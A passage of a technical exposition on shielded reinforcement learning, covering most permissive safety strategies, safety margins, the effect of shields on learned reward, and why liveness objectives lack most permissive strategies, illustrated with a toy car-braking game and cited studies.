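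This assumes that play can reach the state under the rival shield. The earlier strategy that keeps a parked car still but allows everything at other speeds is a counterexample. As a shield, it is correct from a standstill, but it rejects nothing at d = 7, v = 2. In the theorem, "correct" must therefore mean correct from every winning state, the same condition that made it safe to combine strategies.

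Cano Córdoba's definition also corrects an earlier one, from 2017, which required a shield to allow any run that never reaches a bad state. Suppose the car accelerates at d = 7, v = 2, never slips, and brakes from then on. It passes through d = 4 and d = 2 and stops at d = 1 without a crash. The 2017 definition would require a shield to allow this run, but no safe shield could do so, because nobody can know when the car accelerates that it will not slip. Cano Córdoba makes the same point with a small game in which a run leaves the winning region and avoids a bad state only because of the environment's moves.

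### Choosing the replacement

A post-shield must also choose a replacement for each action it blocks, and the theorem does not specify which one. All post-shields built on the most permissive strategy have the same interference sets, but they can differ in how many times they intervene in a run.

Suppose the car starts at d = 7, v = 2 and never slips, and the agent always chooses to accelerate. One post-shield replaces each blocked action with the fastest allowed one, and another replaces it with braking whenever the car is moving. The first intervenes in all of the next eight steps, because it keeps the car as close to the limit as the rules permit. The second intervenes in only five, because braking brings the car back to states where the agent may accelerate again.

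Könighofer and colleagues suggest picking a replacement similar to the action the agent chose, or the agent's second choice if it ranks its actions. Cano Córdoba instead scores the states a replacement is likely to lead to, using one of two measures. *Robustness* is the length of the shortest path from a state to an unsafe one. *Controllability* is the longest delay in the shield's observations under which the state can still be kept safe. In a simulated grid world with delayed observations, post-shields that maximised either score tended to need fewer interventions.

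Counting interventions may still be too crude a measure of interference. Cano Córdoba notes that minimal correctness gives every intervention the same weight, whereas an emergency stop on a motorway is more serious than a slightly slower start. To account for the difference, a designer has to weight each intervention by its severity and minimise the total. Interventions also affect what the agent learns, and a count doesn't measure that effect.

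### At the edge of the winning region

A shield that interferes least blocks only actions that are unsafe according to the model, so it adds no safety margin beyond the one already in the model. Keeping the agent away from the edge of the winning region would require blocking some safe actions too.

Suppose the car is at d = 9, v = 3. The shield allows it to keep its speed. It slips one cell and reaches d = 5, still at speed 3. This state is in the winning region, and the only allowed action is to brake. But the road is icy, and the car slips two cells, which is impossible in the model. It covers four cells and ends the step at d = 1 with speed 2. The controller brakes again, but the car slips one cell, which the model allows, and hits the wall.

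Under the shield, a car that starts from a standstill at d = 10 never reaches speed 3, but it can still crash on ice. It can get to d = 2 at speed 2, where a single slip of two cells makes it crash immediately, even though the controller brakes.

Once the environment does something the model rules out, the shield gives no further protection. The car's table has no allowed action at d = 1, v = 2, because that state is outside the winning region. In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, the game moves to the paradise state, where the pre-shield allows every action. A tank that sprang a leak would therefore lose its protection at the first reading the model rules out. Könighofer and colleagues recommend preparing a fallback, such as braking, landing, or taking the safest action available. The car's fallback is to brake, which was not enough in the run above.

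The more thorough remedy is to model the ice and solve the game again. If the car can slip 0, 1 or 2 cells, then at speeds 1, 2 and 3 it covers at most 3, 4 and 5 cells in a step. After that step, it needs another 0, 3 and 7 free cells to stop safely, so the new thresholds are 3, 7 and 12 cells.

| New speed | Smallest d, slips of 0 to 1 | Smallest d, slips of 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
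| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 9 | 12 |

The road is only 10 cells long, so the new shield never lets the car reach or stay at speed 3. The winning region shrinks from 37 states to 34, and the number of allowed state-action pairs falls from 71 to 58. All 13 lost pairs were safe on a dry road.

Each shield interferes as little as possible in the model it was built for. The second shield is also correct in the first model, but it interferes more than necessary there because it is designed to be safe on ice. Which shield to use depends on how confident the designer is that the car never slips two cells.

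### How much margin?

Adding margin by making the worst case worse is crude, because the new model lets the environment use the extra slip at every step. In *Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers*, Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann (2017) instead treat such slips as rare disturbances and count how many the controller can survive, without assuming how often they happen. A strategy is k-resilient from a state if it wins every play with fewer than k disturbances, and the *resilience* of a state is the largest value that any strategy achieves there. A losing state has resilience 0, and a state from which the controller wins only if no disturbance occurs has resilience 1.

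If a slip of two cells counts as a disturbance, the controller can survive any number of disturbances from 34 of the car's 37 winning states. These are exactly the winning states of the game with ice. At d = 5, v = 3 and at d = 2, v = 2, the controller cannot be sure of surviving even one disturbance, and at d = 6, v = 3 it can survive one but not two. A designer can use these numbers to find the winning states that tolerate few disturbances, and perhaps add margin only there.

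Neider and colleagues credit earlier work by Dallal, Neider and Tabuada with using the most permissive strategy to solve the problem for safety games. Since this strategy includes every safe action, the controller can choose the ones that avoid harmful disturbances. Permissiveness is therefore useful for caution too, as long as the controller considers the safety margin when choosing. A learning agent that receives only rewards won't necessarily do this.

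Data can help engineers decide which events to include in the model, but it isn't enough on its own. If they record 1,000 steps of driving and never see a slip of two cells, a standard 95% confidence interval still allows such slips a probability of up to about 0.37%. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such intervals can never prove a transition impossible, however many samples there are. A common workaround is to assume that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability. Enough samples without a slip of two cells would then justify leaving it out of the model.

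Some methods start with no model. In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) build an approximate model while the agent learns, and keep updating the shield to match. Their shield allows untried actions, because otherwise the agent could not explore. They compare it with *safe padding*, an earlier method that also learns a model but blocks actions that bring the agent too close to danger, as a buffer against unexpected transitions. In their experiments, the dynamic shield significantly reduced undesired events during training, but it could not rule them out because an untried action may be harmful.

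Hamel-De le Court and colleagues measured the trade-off between permissiveness and margin when the model is estimated from data. Their shields keep the probability of a violation below a threshold instead of ruling violations out, but model error affects them in much the same way. The researchers took between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action in simulated tasks, including media streaming and versions of Pac-Man. One kind of shield treated the estimated probabilities as exact. With small and moderate samples, agents using it often earned high rewards but frequently exceeded the violation threshold.

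The other kind of shield guarded against every set of probabilities compatible with the data at 95% confidence. It met the threshold throughout, but agents earned less when data were scarce. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, the smallest samples left so much uncertainty that no such shield could be built. As the samples grew, the range of possible models narrowed and the shield allowed more, until rewards approached those of a shield that used the true probabilities.

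## Does a most permissive shield cost the learner any reward?

A designer computes the most permissive strategy without looking at rewards, so the shield may well block the action that would have earned the most reward. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a common belief that safety filters, which override unsafe actions as post-shields do, reduce performance and hinder learning.

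A most permissive shield does not lower the best return that a safe policy can earn, if "safe" means safe in every environment the abstraction allows. Policies that take small risks, or that rely on facts missing from the abstraction, can earn more than the shield permits. The shield can also make learning faster or slower.

### The best safe policy survives

In every winning state of the agent's MDP, the shield removes the actions that the most permissive strategy forbids. This leaves a smaller MDP with the same rewards and probabilities. The most permissive strategy is winning and includes every other winning strategy, so the policies of the smaller MDP are exactly the safe ones, and the best of them is the best safe policy. This holds for any reward function, so the designer can build the shield before anyone chooses the rewards.

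Suppose the car starts from a standstill at d = 10 and earns a reward of 1 when it first comes within two cells of the wall, with a discount factor of 0.9. On a road where it never slips, the most permissive shield lets it accelerate twice, keep its speed for two steps and then brake. It passes through d = 9, 7, 5 and 3 and reaches d = 2 in the fifth step, which gives a return of 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. No safe policy can guarantee an earlier arrival.

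A shield that enforces a speed limit of 1 also prevents every crash, but the car then needs eight steps to reach d = 2, and its return falls to 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. The limit removes the faster safe policies without making the car any safer in the model. With a different reward, such as one for standing still, the same limit would not reduce the return. Depending on the reward, a stricter shield may remove the best safe policy, whereas the most permissive shield never does.

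### Learning against the worst case

Wen and colleagues turned this argument into a theorem in 2015. In their setting, the agent and the environment take turns, and each move has exactly one outcome. The rewards are never negative, and the agent finds out what they are only by collecting them. It wants the best worst case. If μ is a strategy and s a state, its value is

J(μ, s) = inf (R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …),

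where R₁, R₂ and so on are the rewards along a play, and the infimum (the greatest lower bound) covers all plays from s that can occur under μ.

Their method computes the most permissive strategy, removes every transition it forbids, and lets the agent learn in the remaining game. The agent can use maximin-Q, a variant of Q-learning. Q-learning estimates, for each state and action, the return from taking that action and then acting as well as possible. Maximin-Q also assumes that the environment always responds with the move that minimizes the agent's return.

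Theorem 1 covers safety requirements that combine a condition on the start of play with a condition on every step. The most permissive strategy is quick to compute for requirements of this form. For these requirements, the method yields a winning strategy that maximises J from every initial state, provided the usual convergence conditions for the learning algorithm hold. The argument relies only on having a winning strategy that includes all other winning strategies, so it also applies to other safety requirements for which the designer can compute such a strategy.

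The environment that gives the learner the least reward can differ from the most dangerous one. In the car example, a slip never delays the car's arrival, so the reward is lowest on a road without slips. The shield still has to guard against slips, but the learner can plan as if they never happen and be sure of arriving by the fifth step.

Wen and colleagues tested the method on the game with two robots on a grid. The controller's robot earned 1 for each move that left the robots diagonal to each other, again with a discount factor of 0.9. If it needs at least k steps to reach such a position, it can earn at most 0.9ᵏ/(1 − 0.9). On the 4 × 4 grid, k is never more than 3, and the learned values settled at 10, 9, 8.1 and 7.29. These equal the limits for k = 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the agent had learned an optimal strategy within the shielded game.

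### Average rewards and safety filters

Most reinforcement learning aims for a high average return instead of the best worst case. Oh and colleagues proved a corresponding theorem for this aim, which also covers continuous states and actions. Let A_safe(s) be the set of actions in state s that are certain to keep the agent in the largest region where it can stay safe forever. A *perfect filter* φ takes the agent's proposed action a and returns an action φ(s, a), subject to two conditions:

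- φ(s, a) is always in A_safe(s);
- φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already in A_safe(s).

A post-shield built from the most permissive strategy has the same form. The proof compares two ways of choosing an action. Let V be any estimate of the return from each state, and let s′ be the next state. Then

max over all a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)] } = max over a in A_safe(s) of { r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] }.

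An agent that proposes any action and lets the filter correct it can do exactly as well as one that chooses directly from the safe actions. It can't do better, because the filter makes every proposal safe, and it can't do worse, because the filter leaves safe proposals unchanged. A speed limit, however, does change some safe proposals. It replaces a safe proposal to drive at speed 2 with a slower action, so the agent has fewer actions available and may do worse.

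Repeating either calculation, each time using the result as the new V, converges to a single limit, the best achievable return. The two calculations agree for every V, so their limits are equal, and the best return under the filter equals the best return of any safe policy. This is true whichever safe action replaces a blocked one, so the choice of replacement doesn't affect the best achievable return, although it can affect how quickly the agent learns.

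The theorem assumes that training starts in the safe region, that rewards are bounded, and that the probabilities, the rewards and the filter never change. It also assumes a perfect filter exists for the real environment. Oh and colleagues define their filter on the original MDP, and they point out that engineers build shields on finite abstractions instead. Their benchmark is the best policy that is safe with probability 1 in the real environment. A shield is guaranteed to match this benchmark only if its abstraction allows only behavior that is possible in that environment.

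### Will the agent find the best policy?

The agent may fail to learn the best safe policy even though the shield permits it. Alshiekh and colleagues give conditions under which an algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs also converges under a shield. They treat the agent as learning in a larger MDP, where each state combines a state of the environment with a state of the shield.

For this to work, the agent generally has to see the shield's state. Suppose the water tank's valve is open and the agent proposes to close it. The shield may allow this if the valve opened three seconds ago, but keeps the valve open if it opened one second ago. An agent that sees only the water level can't distinguish these cases, even though the same action has different effects in them. The car's agent needs no extra information, because d and v already determine which actions the shield allows.

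If the shield has to pick a replacement action outside the agent's ranking, it may pick at random, but the probabilities must also stay the same over time. They may depend on the state of the environment, the state of the shield and the ranking. Könighofer and colleagues likewise require that a pre-shield's restrictions not change during learning. This guarantee does not cover the shields of Waga and colleagues, which are updated as the agent learns more about its environment, at least until they stop changing.

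These results extend an algorithm's convergence guarantee to the shielded setting, so they apply only to algorithms that already have one. Oh and colleagues note that the algorithm's other requirements, such as trying every state and action often enough, must still hold under the filter. Q-learning with a table of values has such a guarantee. Deep reinforcement learning, which replaces the table with a neural network, generally does not, and many of the experiments below use it.

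### Rewards that the shield rules out

The theorems compare the shielded agent only with safe policies, and a policy that accepts a small risk may earn more. Suppose the car has reached d = 7, v = 2 and slips with probability one in ten at each step. If it accelerates, which the shield forbids, it will certainly come within two cells of the wall in two steps, for a return of 0.9 counted from this point. If it brakes from then on, it crashes with probability 2.8%. Under the shield it usually needs three steps, and its expected return is 0.819. With these numbers, the risky policy earns more on average unless the penalty for a crash is more than about 3.6 times the reward for arriving. The penalty should be far higher for a real car, but it might not be for a slow robot that bumps into a padded wall.

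Könighofer and colleagues observed a loss of this kind in a simulation of a delivery drone. In each cell of a grid, the wind had a 5% chance of pushing the drone off course. They trained agents without a shield and with shields that limited the probability of a collision within 20 steps to 0, 0.03 or 0.05. The zero-risk shield made the drone fly around a building, which was the longest route and gave a lower final reward. The other two shields let it fly between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls. Agents with these two shields learned faster and earned more reward than the unshielded agent and the agent with the zero-risk shield.

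The abstraction can reduce reward even if the agent takes no real risk. If the road is in fact always dry, the car can safely accelerate three times from a standstill and then brake, reaching d = 2 in the fourth step. The return is 0.9³, or about 0.73, compared with 0.66 under the shield. The shield blocks this policy because the model includes slips that never occur.

Coarse models of continuous systems have a similar effect. Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, play the safety game on regions of continuous states, so their shield may forbid an action throughout a large region because the action is dangerous in a small part of it. Smaller regions reduce this loss but make the game larger.

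### Adding or removing a shield after training

The theorem on filters applies to an agent that trains with the filter and keeps it afterwards. Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues found that agents with a shield throughout learning did better than agents that received one only after learning. An agent that learns without a shield plans to take actions that the shield later overrides, so the rest of its plan may no longer make sense.

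A shield can stop an agent from ever reaching its goal, as Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) show in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on a small grid with Dyna-Q, a form of Q-learning that also practises on a learned model of the environment, then placed new obstacles across the path it had learned. A shield that replaced every unsafe move with a stop kept the agent safe, but the agent stayed in front of the obstacles forever. An agent retrained on the new grid found the shortest safe path to the goal.

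Their alternative chooses the replacement by looking ahead. If the agent's policy might become unsafe within the next N steps, the shield makes a temporary copy of the learned values for nearby states, updates it by simulating moves with the shield switched on, and picks a good action according to the updated values. Jin and colleagues argue that this leads to the best safe behaviour if the model is complete, the obstacles don't move, the simulation covers every reachable state and the learning settings are suitable. In practice they used short horizons. The table shows the number of steps the agents took, divided by the smallest possible number and averaged over several starting cells.

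| Method | New obstacles | Gate that opens at step three |
|---|---|---|
| Replace unsafe moves with a stop | Never arrived | 1.000 |
| Look ahead, N = 0 | Never arrived | 1.073 |
| Look ahead, N = 1 | 1.062 | 1.058 |
| Look ahead, N = 2 | 1.046 | 1.050 |
| Train again on the new grid | 1.000 | 1.354 |

In the gate task, stopping was the best response because the gate soon opened. Jin and colleagues note that an agent that only stopped would have kept waiting even if the gate had stayed shut for much longer. Part of the remaining gap for the look-ahead shields comes from occasional random moves, which the researchers kept so that the agent could escape loops. Looking ahead also takes longer to compute. With new obstacles, each step took 1.15 seconds at N = 1 and 1.76 seconds at N = 2.

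Removing a shield after training is more dangerous than adding one. Suppose the car's agent always picks the highest available speed, and a post-shield replaces each blocked action with the fastest allowed one. From a standstill at d = 10, this car reaches d = 2 in five steps on a road without slips. This is as fast as any safe policy can guarantee, so the agent has no reason to change. Without the shield, the same agent drives through d = 9, 7, 4 and 1 and hits the wall in the fifth step.

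Alshiekh and colleagues therefore keep the shield in place after training. They consider penalizing the agent whenever the shield blocks its choice, so that it learns to avoid unsafe actions without ever taking them. But they note that unsafe actions may remain in the final policy even then.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) notes that an agent comes to rely so heavily on its shield that it cannot cope if the shield is suddenly removed. It proposes applying the shield with a probability that decreases over time, so that the agent gradually experiences the consequences of unsafe actions. This may be acceptable in a simulator, but safety is no longer guaranteed later in training.

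### Experiments on reward and learning speed

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in five simulated tasks. The learners stored their value estimates in tables for the grid worlds and the water tank, and used deep neural networks for the car and the video game *Seaquest*, in which the player steers a submarine.

| Task | What the shield prevented | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9 grid | Hitting walls, or staying on a bomb for more than two steps | The shielded agent learned faster and reached the highest reward; an unshielded agent with large penalties did not reach it |
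| 15 × 9 grid | Hitting walls or a moving opponent | Only one version of the shielded agent found the best path |
| Car driving around a block | Hitting walls | The shielded car learned faster and never crashed; the unshielded car was still crashing at the end |
| *Seaquest* | Running out of oxygen, or surfacing too early without any rescued divers | The shield did not change performance |
| Water tank | Overflowing, running dry, or moving the valve too soon | Shielded and unshielded agents found an optimal policy, the shielded ones much sooner |

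In the 15 × 9 grid, the successful agent ranked three actions at each step and received no penalty for blocked ones. Agents that proposed only one action, or that received penalties, settled on worse paths. All the agents had to obey the same safety rule, so the best path was open to each. Penalties for blocked actions don't change which safe policy is best, because that policy never needs to propose a blocked action. The difference must have come from the learning process. An agent that ranked three actions could update its estimates for up to four actions in a single step, compared with two for an agent that proposed only one.

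More recent experiments also found large gains in learning speed. Könighofer and colleagues trained a delivery drone to avoid buildings and a second drone, which their shield treated as an opponent trying to collide. Over five runs, the shielded and unshielded agents ended with similar average rewards, but the shielded agent reached that level in a fraction of the time and never collided.

Pranger and Könighofer found a bigger difference in the two grid worlds where their unshielded agents had failed to stay safe. In the world with lava, they used shields with risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001. With either shield, the agent earned a high reward early in training and rarely slid into the lava. In the world with an adversary, the shield allowed no risk, and the agent quickly learned to reach the goal. The adversary experiment is the closer test of a most permissive strategy, because the lava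 shields tolerate some risk.

A shield cannot raise the best achievable reward, since it removes policies and adds none. If a shielded agent earns more than an unshielded one on the same rewards, the unshielded agent has not found its best policy. This advantage matters in practice because training is finite, but it does not follow from the theorems about the best safe policy. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that shielded agents learn faster because they spend more of their time on useful, safe experience, especially when rewards are rare. They also warn that shielding can slow learning, because visiting unsafe states may help an agent understand its task.

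Oh and colleagues tested their theorem with a simulated car with two driven wheels and a free-rolling rear wheel. In one task it had to reach a goal without hitting pillars or a wall, and in another it had to drive quickly around a circle inside a wall. They could not compute a perfect filter for such a complex system, so they trained neural networks to approximate one and used them in two ways. A *value-based* filter estimates directly whether an action is safe. A *rollout-based* filter simulates the action followed by a cautious fallback policy, and allows the action if the car can then stop safely.

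Across five runs per task, the rollout-based filter prevented every violation. The value-based filter allowed some, but fewer than either of two unfiltered methods, one of which was designed to limit violations. Final returns under both filters matched or exceeded those of the unfiltered agents. On the circle, the agent with the rollout-based filter learned fastest and earned clearly more than the rest. This filter can be stricter than a perfect one, because it blocks an action if its fallback policy fails to stop the car, even if another policy could. These tasks apparently did not require the actions it blocked.

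In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) applied the same theorem to a humanoid robot with 29 joints. They trained the robot's walking policy through a learned filter that changes unsafe actions as little as possible. In a simulated task that combined walking with keeping clear of a protected region, the robot was safe 99.95% of the time and kept 97% of the return it earned without a filter. They stress that the theorem does not guarantee this performance, because their filter is approximate. The robot may have lost the other 3% because it had to avoid the region, which the unfiltered robot was free to enter, or because of errors in the filter.

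### What the experiments can show about permissiveness

Nearly all of these experiments compare a shielded agent with an unshielded one. They show that a shielded agent can learn fast and earn high rewards, but not that its shield has to be the most permissive one. A stricter shield might have done as well or better in the same tasks.

The shields in the drone experiment with wind differed in how much they allowed, but their guarantees also differed. The shield that let the drone fly between the buildings was more permissive because it allowed more risk. The two filters for the simulated car differed in reliability as well as strictness. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) measures permissiveness as the share of actions that each shield allows, but compares it with safety, not reward.

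A direct test would compare two shields that give the same guarantee, using the same environment and learning algorithm, so that only the set of allowed actions differs. The most permissive shield and the speed limit for the car are such a pair. After enough training, the more permissive shield should never give a lower return. It might give a lower return early in training, because the agent has more state-action pairs to explore. Starting from a standstill at d = 10, the car's agent can encounter 52 of them under the most permissive shield and 38 under the speed limit.

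Wen and colleagues came closest to such a test, in a game where the robot also had to keep returning to certain cells. As they used a counter to make the strategy more permissive in several stages, both the learned reward and the learning time increased.

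## Why do liveness objectives have no most permissive strategy?

The most permissive shield for the car lets it stand at d = 10 forever. A designer could rule this out by also requiring the car to eventually come within one cell of the wall (d = 0 or 1). This is a *liveness* objective, a requirement that something good eventually happens or keeps happening. When a play breaks a safety requirement, some finite beginning of the play is already beyond repair by any continuation. Wen and colleagues specify that for a liveness requirement, by contrast, every finite beginning has some continuation that meets the requirement.

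All 37 winning states are still winning under the new requirement. From each of them, the controller can bring the car to speed 1, hold that speed until d is 0 or 1, and then stop. Speed 1 is safe as long as d is at least 2, and each step covers at least one cell, so the car arrives. But the designer runs into a problem when looking for a single strategy that includes all the ways of winning.

### Waiting, but not forever

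Suppose the car is standing at d = 10. For each number k, there is a winning strategy that lets the car wait for up to k steps and then makes it drive to the wall. A most permissive strategy would have to include all of these strategies. After any n steps of waiting, it would have to allow another, because the strategy for k = n + 1 does. It would therefore allow the car to wait forever and never reach the goal, so it would not be a winning strategy.

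There is not even a maximal winning strategy. Every winning strategy must forbid waiting at d = 10 after some number of steps, but a designer can always allow one more step of waiting there, followed by the drive to the wall. The new strategy still wins, and it allows everything the old one did and more.

Zhu and De Giacomo, in *Synthesis of Maximally Permissive Strategies for LTLf Specifications*, use a similar argument for the requirement "eventually b", where b is an output that the agent controls. They suppose that one winning strategy includes all the others. It must have a longest delay before b, because a strategy that allowed arbitrarily long delays would also allow b never to happen. But a strategy that delays b by one more step also wins, and the supposed strategy does not include it.

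The argument relies on strategies with memory because the controller has to count its steps. Among memoryless strategies that win from all 37 states, the car game has a greatest one. It allows 62 of the 71 safe state-action pairs and forbids only standing still at speed 0 when d is 2 or more. The car then moves at least one cell every two steps, so it must arrive. But this strategy also forbids waiting for a single step, which would not prevent the car from arriving.

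Other games lack even a greatest memoryless strategy. Ehlers and colleagues give an example in which the controller can move back and forth between states 1 and 2 or go from either to the goal. One memoryless strategy forbids the move from 1 to 2, and another forbids the move from 2 to 1. Both win, but a strategy that allows every move allowed by either one lets the controller go back and forth forever without reaching the goal.

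### Losing plays inside the winning region

Bernet and colleagues prove a general result for *parity games*. In a parity game, each state has a number, and the controller wins an infinite play if the smallest number that occurs infinitely often is even. The car game is a parity game if states with d = 0 or 1 have the number 2 and all other states, including the crash, have the number 1. The car cannot reverse and play cannot leave the crash state, so the controller wins exactly when the car ends up near the wall without crashing.

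Let W be the winning region, and suppose that some infinite play P loses without ever leaving W. In the car game, waiting forever is such a play. Take any winning strategy σ. For each finite prefix u of P, define a new strategy that follows u as long as the environment's moves match it, and switches to σ when u ends or the environment departs from it.

Each of these new strategies wins. Play is still in W at the switch, and σ wins from anywhere in W. The earlier moves don't matter because the parity condition depends only on what happens infinitely often.

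Suppose a strategy τ subsumes all of them. Then τ allows every finite beginning of P. A strategy can only forbid an action after some finite history, so τ never forbids any action in P, and P is one of its behaviours. This holds because the behaviours of a strategy are closed under limits. But P loses, so τ is not a winning strategy.

A game with a most permissive strategy therefore has no losing plays inside its winning region W, so the controller only has to stay in W to win. Even if the game's stated objective is to reach a goal, the game is equivalent to a safety game in which every state outside W is bad, and both games have the same most permissive strategy.

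In a safety game, a strategy can forbid the step that would let play leave W, but in the waiting car example no single step causes the failure.

### What relabelling changes

Declaring all states outside W bad turns any game into one of this form and preserves the winning states, but it can change which plays win. In the car game, this relabelling brings back the original shield with its 71 allowed pairs. Waiting forever at d = 10 loses the game with the goal but wins the relabelled game.

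For this reason, Bernet and colleagues consider only relabellings that leave the most permissive strategy unchanged. They illustrate the problem using a game with two states, A and B. The controller must move from A to B, but at B it can stay or return to A. It loses if it visits A infinitely often, so it can win from both states by eventually staying at B forever. A shield that only keeps play in the winning region would block nothing, so the controller could keep returning to A.

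The relabelled car game still guarantees that the controller can bring the car to the goal from wherever it is, although the controller may never do so. An agent rewarded for arriving may well learn to go there, but the shield no longer ensures that it will.

Büchi games, in which the controller must reach certain states again and again, generally have no most permissive strategy. *A Reactive Synthesis Approach to Supervisory Control of Terminating Processes* (Schmuck, Moor and Schmidt, 2020) describes supervisory control as a cooperative version of these games. This version does have a most permissive strategy because its non-blocking condition is weaker. The supervisor only has to keep the marked states, where the task is finished, within reach, even if reaching them depends on favorable uncontrollable events. The model assumes that the plant will eventually reach them.

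Zhu and De Giacomo keep the stronger requirement and describe all the winning strategies with two strategies instead of one. The first, called deferring, allows any action that keeps play in the winning region until it reaches the goal. The second, called non-deferring, brings play closer to the goal at every step. The agent may follow the first for as long as it likes but must eventually switch to the second. On 391 benchmark problems, computing both took only slightly longer than computing a single winning strategy. However, having to switch eventually is itself a liveness requirement, so a shield that checks one action at a time cannot enforce it without setting a deadline for the switch.

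### Reactive safety

Some specifications contain the word "eventually" and still have a most permissive strategy. Ehlers and Finkbeiner (2011), in *Reactive Safety*, give the example of a coffee machine with two inputs, a coffee button c and an emergency button e, and two outputs, brewing b and a failure signal f. In each cycle, the machine first produces its output and then reads its input. It has to satisfy two formulas:

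- G(c → X(f ∨ F b)): after every coffee request, the machine must signal a failure in the next cycle or eventually brew.
- G(e → X G ¬b): after an emergency stop, the machine must never brew again.

Here G means "always", F means "eventually" and X means "in the next cycle". Together, the formulas are not a safety requirement in the usual sense. If a customer asks for coffee and the machine neither brews it nor signals a failure, the machine can still fulfill the request at any later time, provided nobody presses the emergency button.

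But the machine does not control the emergency button. If it lets one cycle pass without brewing or signalling a failure, someone may press the button, and then the machine can no longer meet both requirements. It therefore has to respond in the next cycle, which is a safety requirement. Ehlers and Finkbeiner give a stricter requirement as the equivalent, that the machine signal a failure immediately after every request. But brewing at once also satisfies both formulas, as long as nobody pressed the emergency button along with the request.

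Ehlers and Finkbeiner define this class of specifications by representing a system as a tree that branches on every possible input and records the system's response. A specification is a *reactive safety* property if every system that violates it has a finite path that no system satisfying the specification contains. In game terms, play has left the winning region by the end of that path, because no strategy can guarantee a win from there.

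Wen and colleagues state that most permissive strategies exist exactly for reactive safety properties. This fits the proof by Bernet and colleagues. A specification belongs to this class exactly when every losing play leaves the winning region. The coffee machine leaves the winning region as soon as it delays a request, whereas the car can delay its trip and remain in a winning state.

A program can test whether a specification belongs to the class. It translates the specification into a deterministic parity automaton, removes the states from which the controller cannot win, and searches the rest for a losing cycle. In the car game, it would find the cycle in which the car stands still at d = 10. If there is no losing cycle, the remaining automaton describes an equivalent safety requirement, and the designer can build a shield from it.

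Ehlers and Finkbeiner prove that this test is 2EXPTIME-complete for formulas of linear temporal logic, so it takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. If the specification is already a nondeterministic Büchi automaton, the test is EXPTIME-complete, so the worst case is singly exponential.

The proof that the test must be this hard uses the same kind of delay as the waiting car. It extends an arbitrary specification with the requirement that a new output *a* occur infinitely often. If some system can meet the original specification, it can also delay *a* arbitrarily long, so the extended specification is not a reactive safety property. If no system can meet the original, every system has failed from the start, and the extended specification counts as reactive safety. Testing the extended specification therefore decides whether any system can meet the original, which is already a 2EXPTIME-complete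 problem.

Ehlers and Finkbeiner also suggest using the test to find mistakes in specifications. For example, a designer who wrote "eventually brew" may have meant to give the machine more time than the emergency rule allows.

### When delay earns more

An agent with a most permissive shield can still find the best safe policy under a safety requirement, but there may be no best policy under a liveness requirement. Wen and colleagues show this with a game that has two states and no environment. In the first state, the agent can stay or move to the second, and it earns 10 either way. It earns nothing in the second state but must eventually visit it.

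With a discount factor of 0.9, staying in the first state forever would earn 100. Every strategy that meets the requirement earns less and could earn more by leaving one step later. Infinite memory would not change this, because any deterministic winning strategy still leaves at some particular step, and another winning strategy leaves after it. Wen and colleagues, however, conclude that an optimal strategy would need infinite memory.

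The loss can in principle be made as small as the designer likes, but in practice it depends on which winning strategies the shield leaves out. In one experiment, Wen and colleagues added a liveness requirement to the example of two robots on a 4 × 4 grid. The controller's robot had to keep visiting two opposite corners, provided that the other robot kept visiting the other two. Wen and colleagues expected almost the same values as without the requirement, since the controller's robot could collect rewards for any finite time before going to a corner. The learned values were lower because the permissive strategy they had extracted left out some winning strategies.

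### Deadlines

A deadline turns the liveness requirement into a safety requirement. Suppose the car has to come within one cell of the wall in at most 20 steps. The designer adds a step counter to the state and declares it bad to reach step 20 with d still above 1. This game has a most permissive strategy. From a standstill at d = 10, the car can be sure of arriving in 6 steps, so the strategy lets it wait up to 14 steps before it must take the fastest safe route. With a deadline of 5 steps, the controller could not win from there.

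The 20-step deadline excludes the play in which the car waits for 15 steps and then drives to the wall, although that play meets the original requirement. A deadline of 30 steps allows it but excludes others. Each extension makes the strategy more permissive, and no deadline is long enough to include every winning play.

If the requirement is to visit a place repeatedly, the counter can restart after each visit. Wen and colleagues tried this on a 3 × 3 grid, where the controller's robot had to keep returning to either of two corners. The best learned value was 8.09 with a counter limit of 4 and 9.86 with a limit of 20, out of a possible 10. The learning time rose from about 10 seconds to 276. A memoryless permissive strategy without a counter reached only 5.74, less than the robot earned under even the tightest limit.

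A fixed deadline can also make a winnable game unwinnable. Suppose a barrier blocks the road, and the car must eventually reach the wall if the barrier eventually opens. The controller can win by waiting for the barrier to open and then driving to the wall. But if the barrier may stay closed for any finite time, the controller cannot guarantee meeting any deadline counted from the start. The designer would have to start counting when the barrier opens and, if it can close again, count only the steps during which it is open.

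## Can added memory recover permissiveness for liveness objectives?

Under a liveness objective, the controller can always delay a little longer, so no winning strategy includes all the others. Bernet and colleagues therefore set a weaker goal, calling a winning strategy *permissive* if it includes every memoryless winning strategy. A permissive strategy may need memory itself, but it may leave out strategies that count steps or otherwise remember the past.

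Every finite parity game has a permissive strategy, because it has only finitely many memoryless strategies. Wen and colleagues suggest tagging each winning one, storing the tags in memory and combining the strategies. One way to do this is to let the controller take an action if at least one tagged strategy allows that action and all the controller's earlier ones. In any infinite play that results, at least one of the finitely many strategies allows every step, and because that strategy is winning, the play wins. The argument fails for the car that waits at d = 10, because there are infinitely many strategies to combine.

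The list of tags can be very long. The car's safety game, for example, has about 1.7 billion safe strategies that are deterministic and memoryless. Bernet and colleagues found a more compact memory made of a few counters.

### Two strategies that do not combine

Bernet and colleagues illustrate the problem using a three-state game in which the controller makes every move. States L and R have the number 2, and state X has the number 1.

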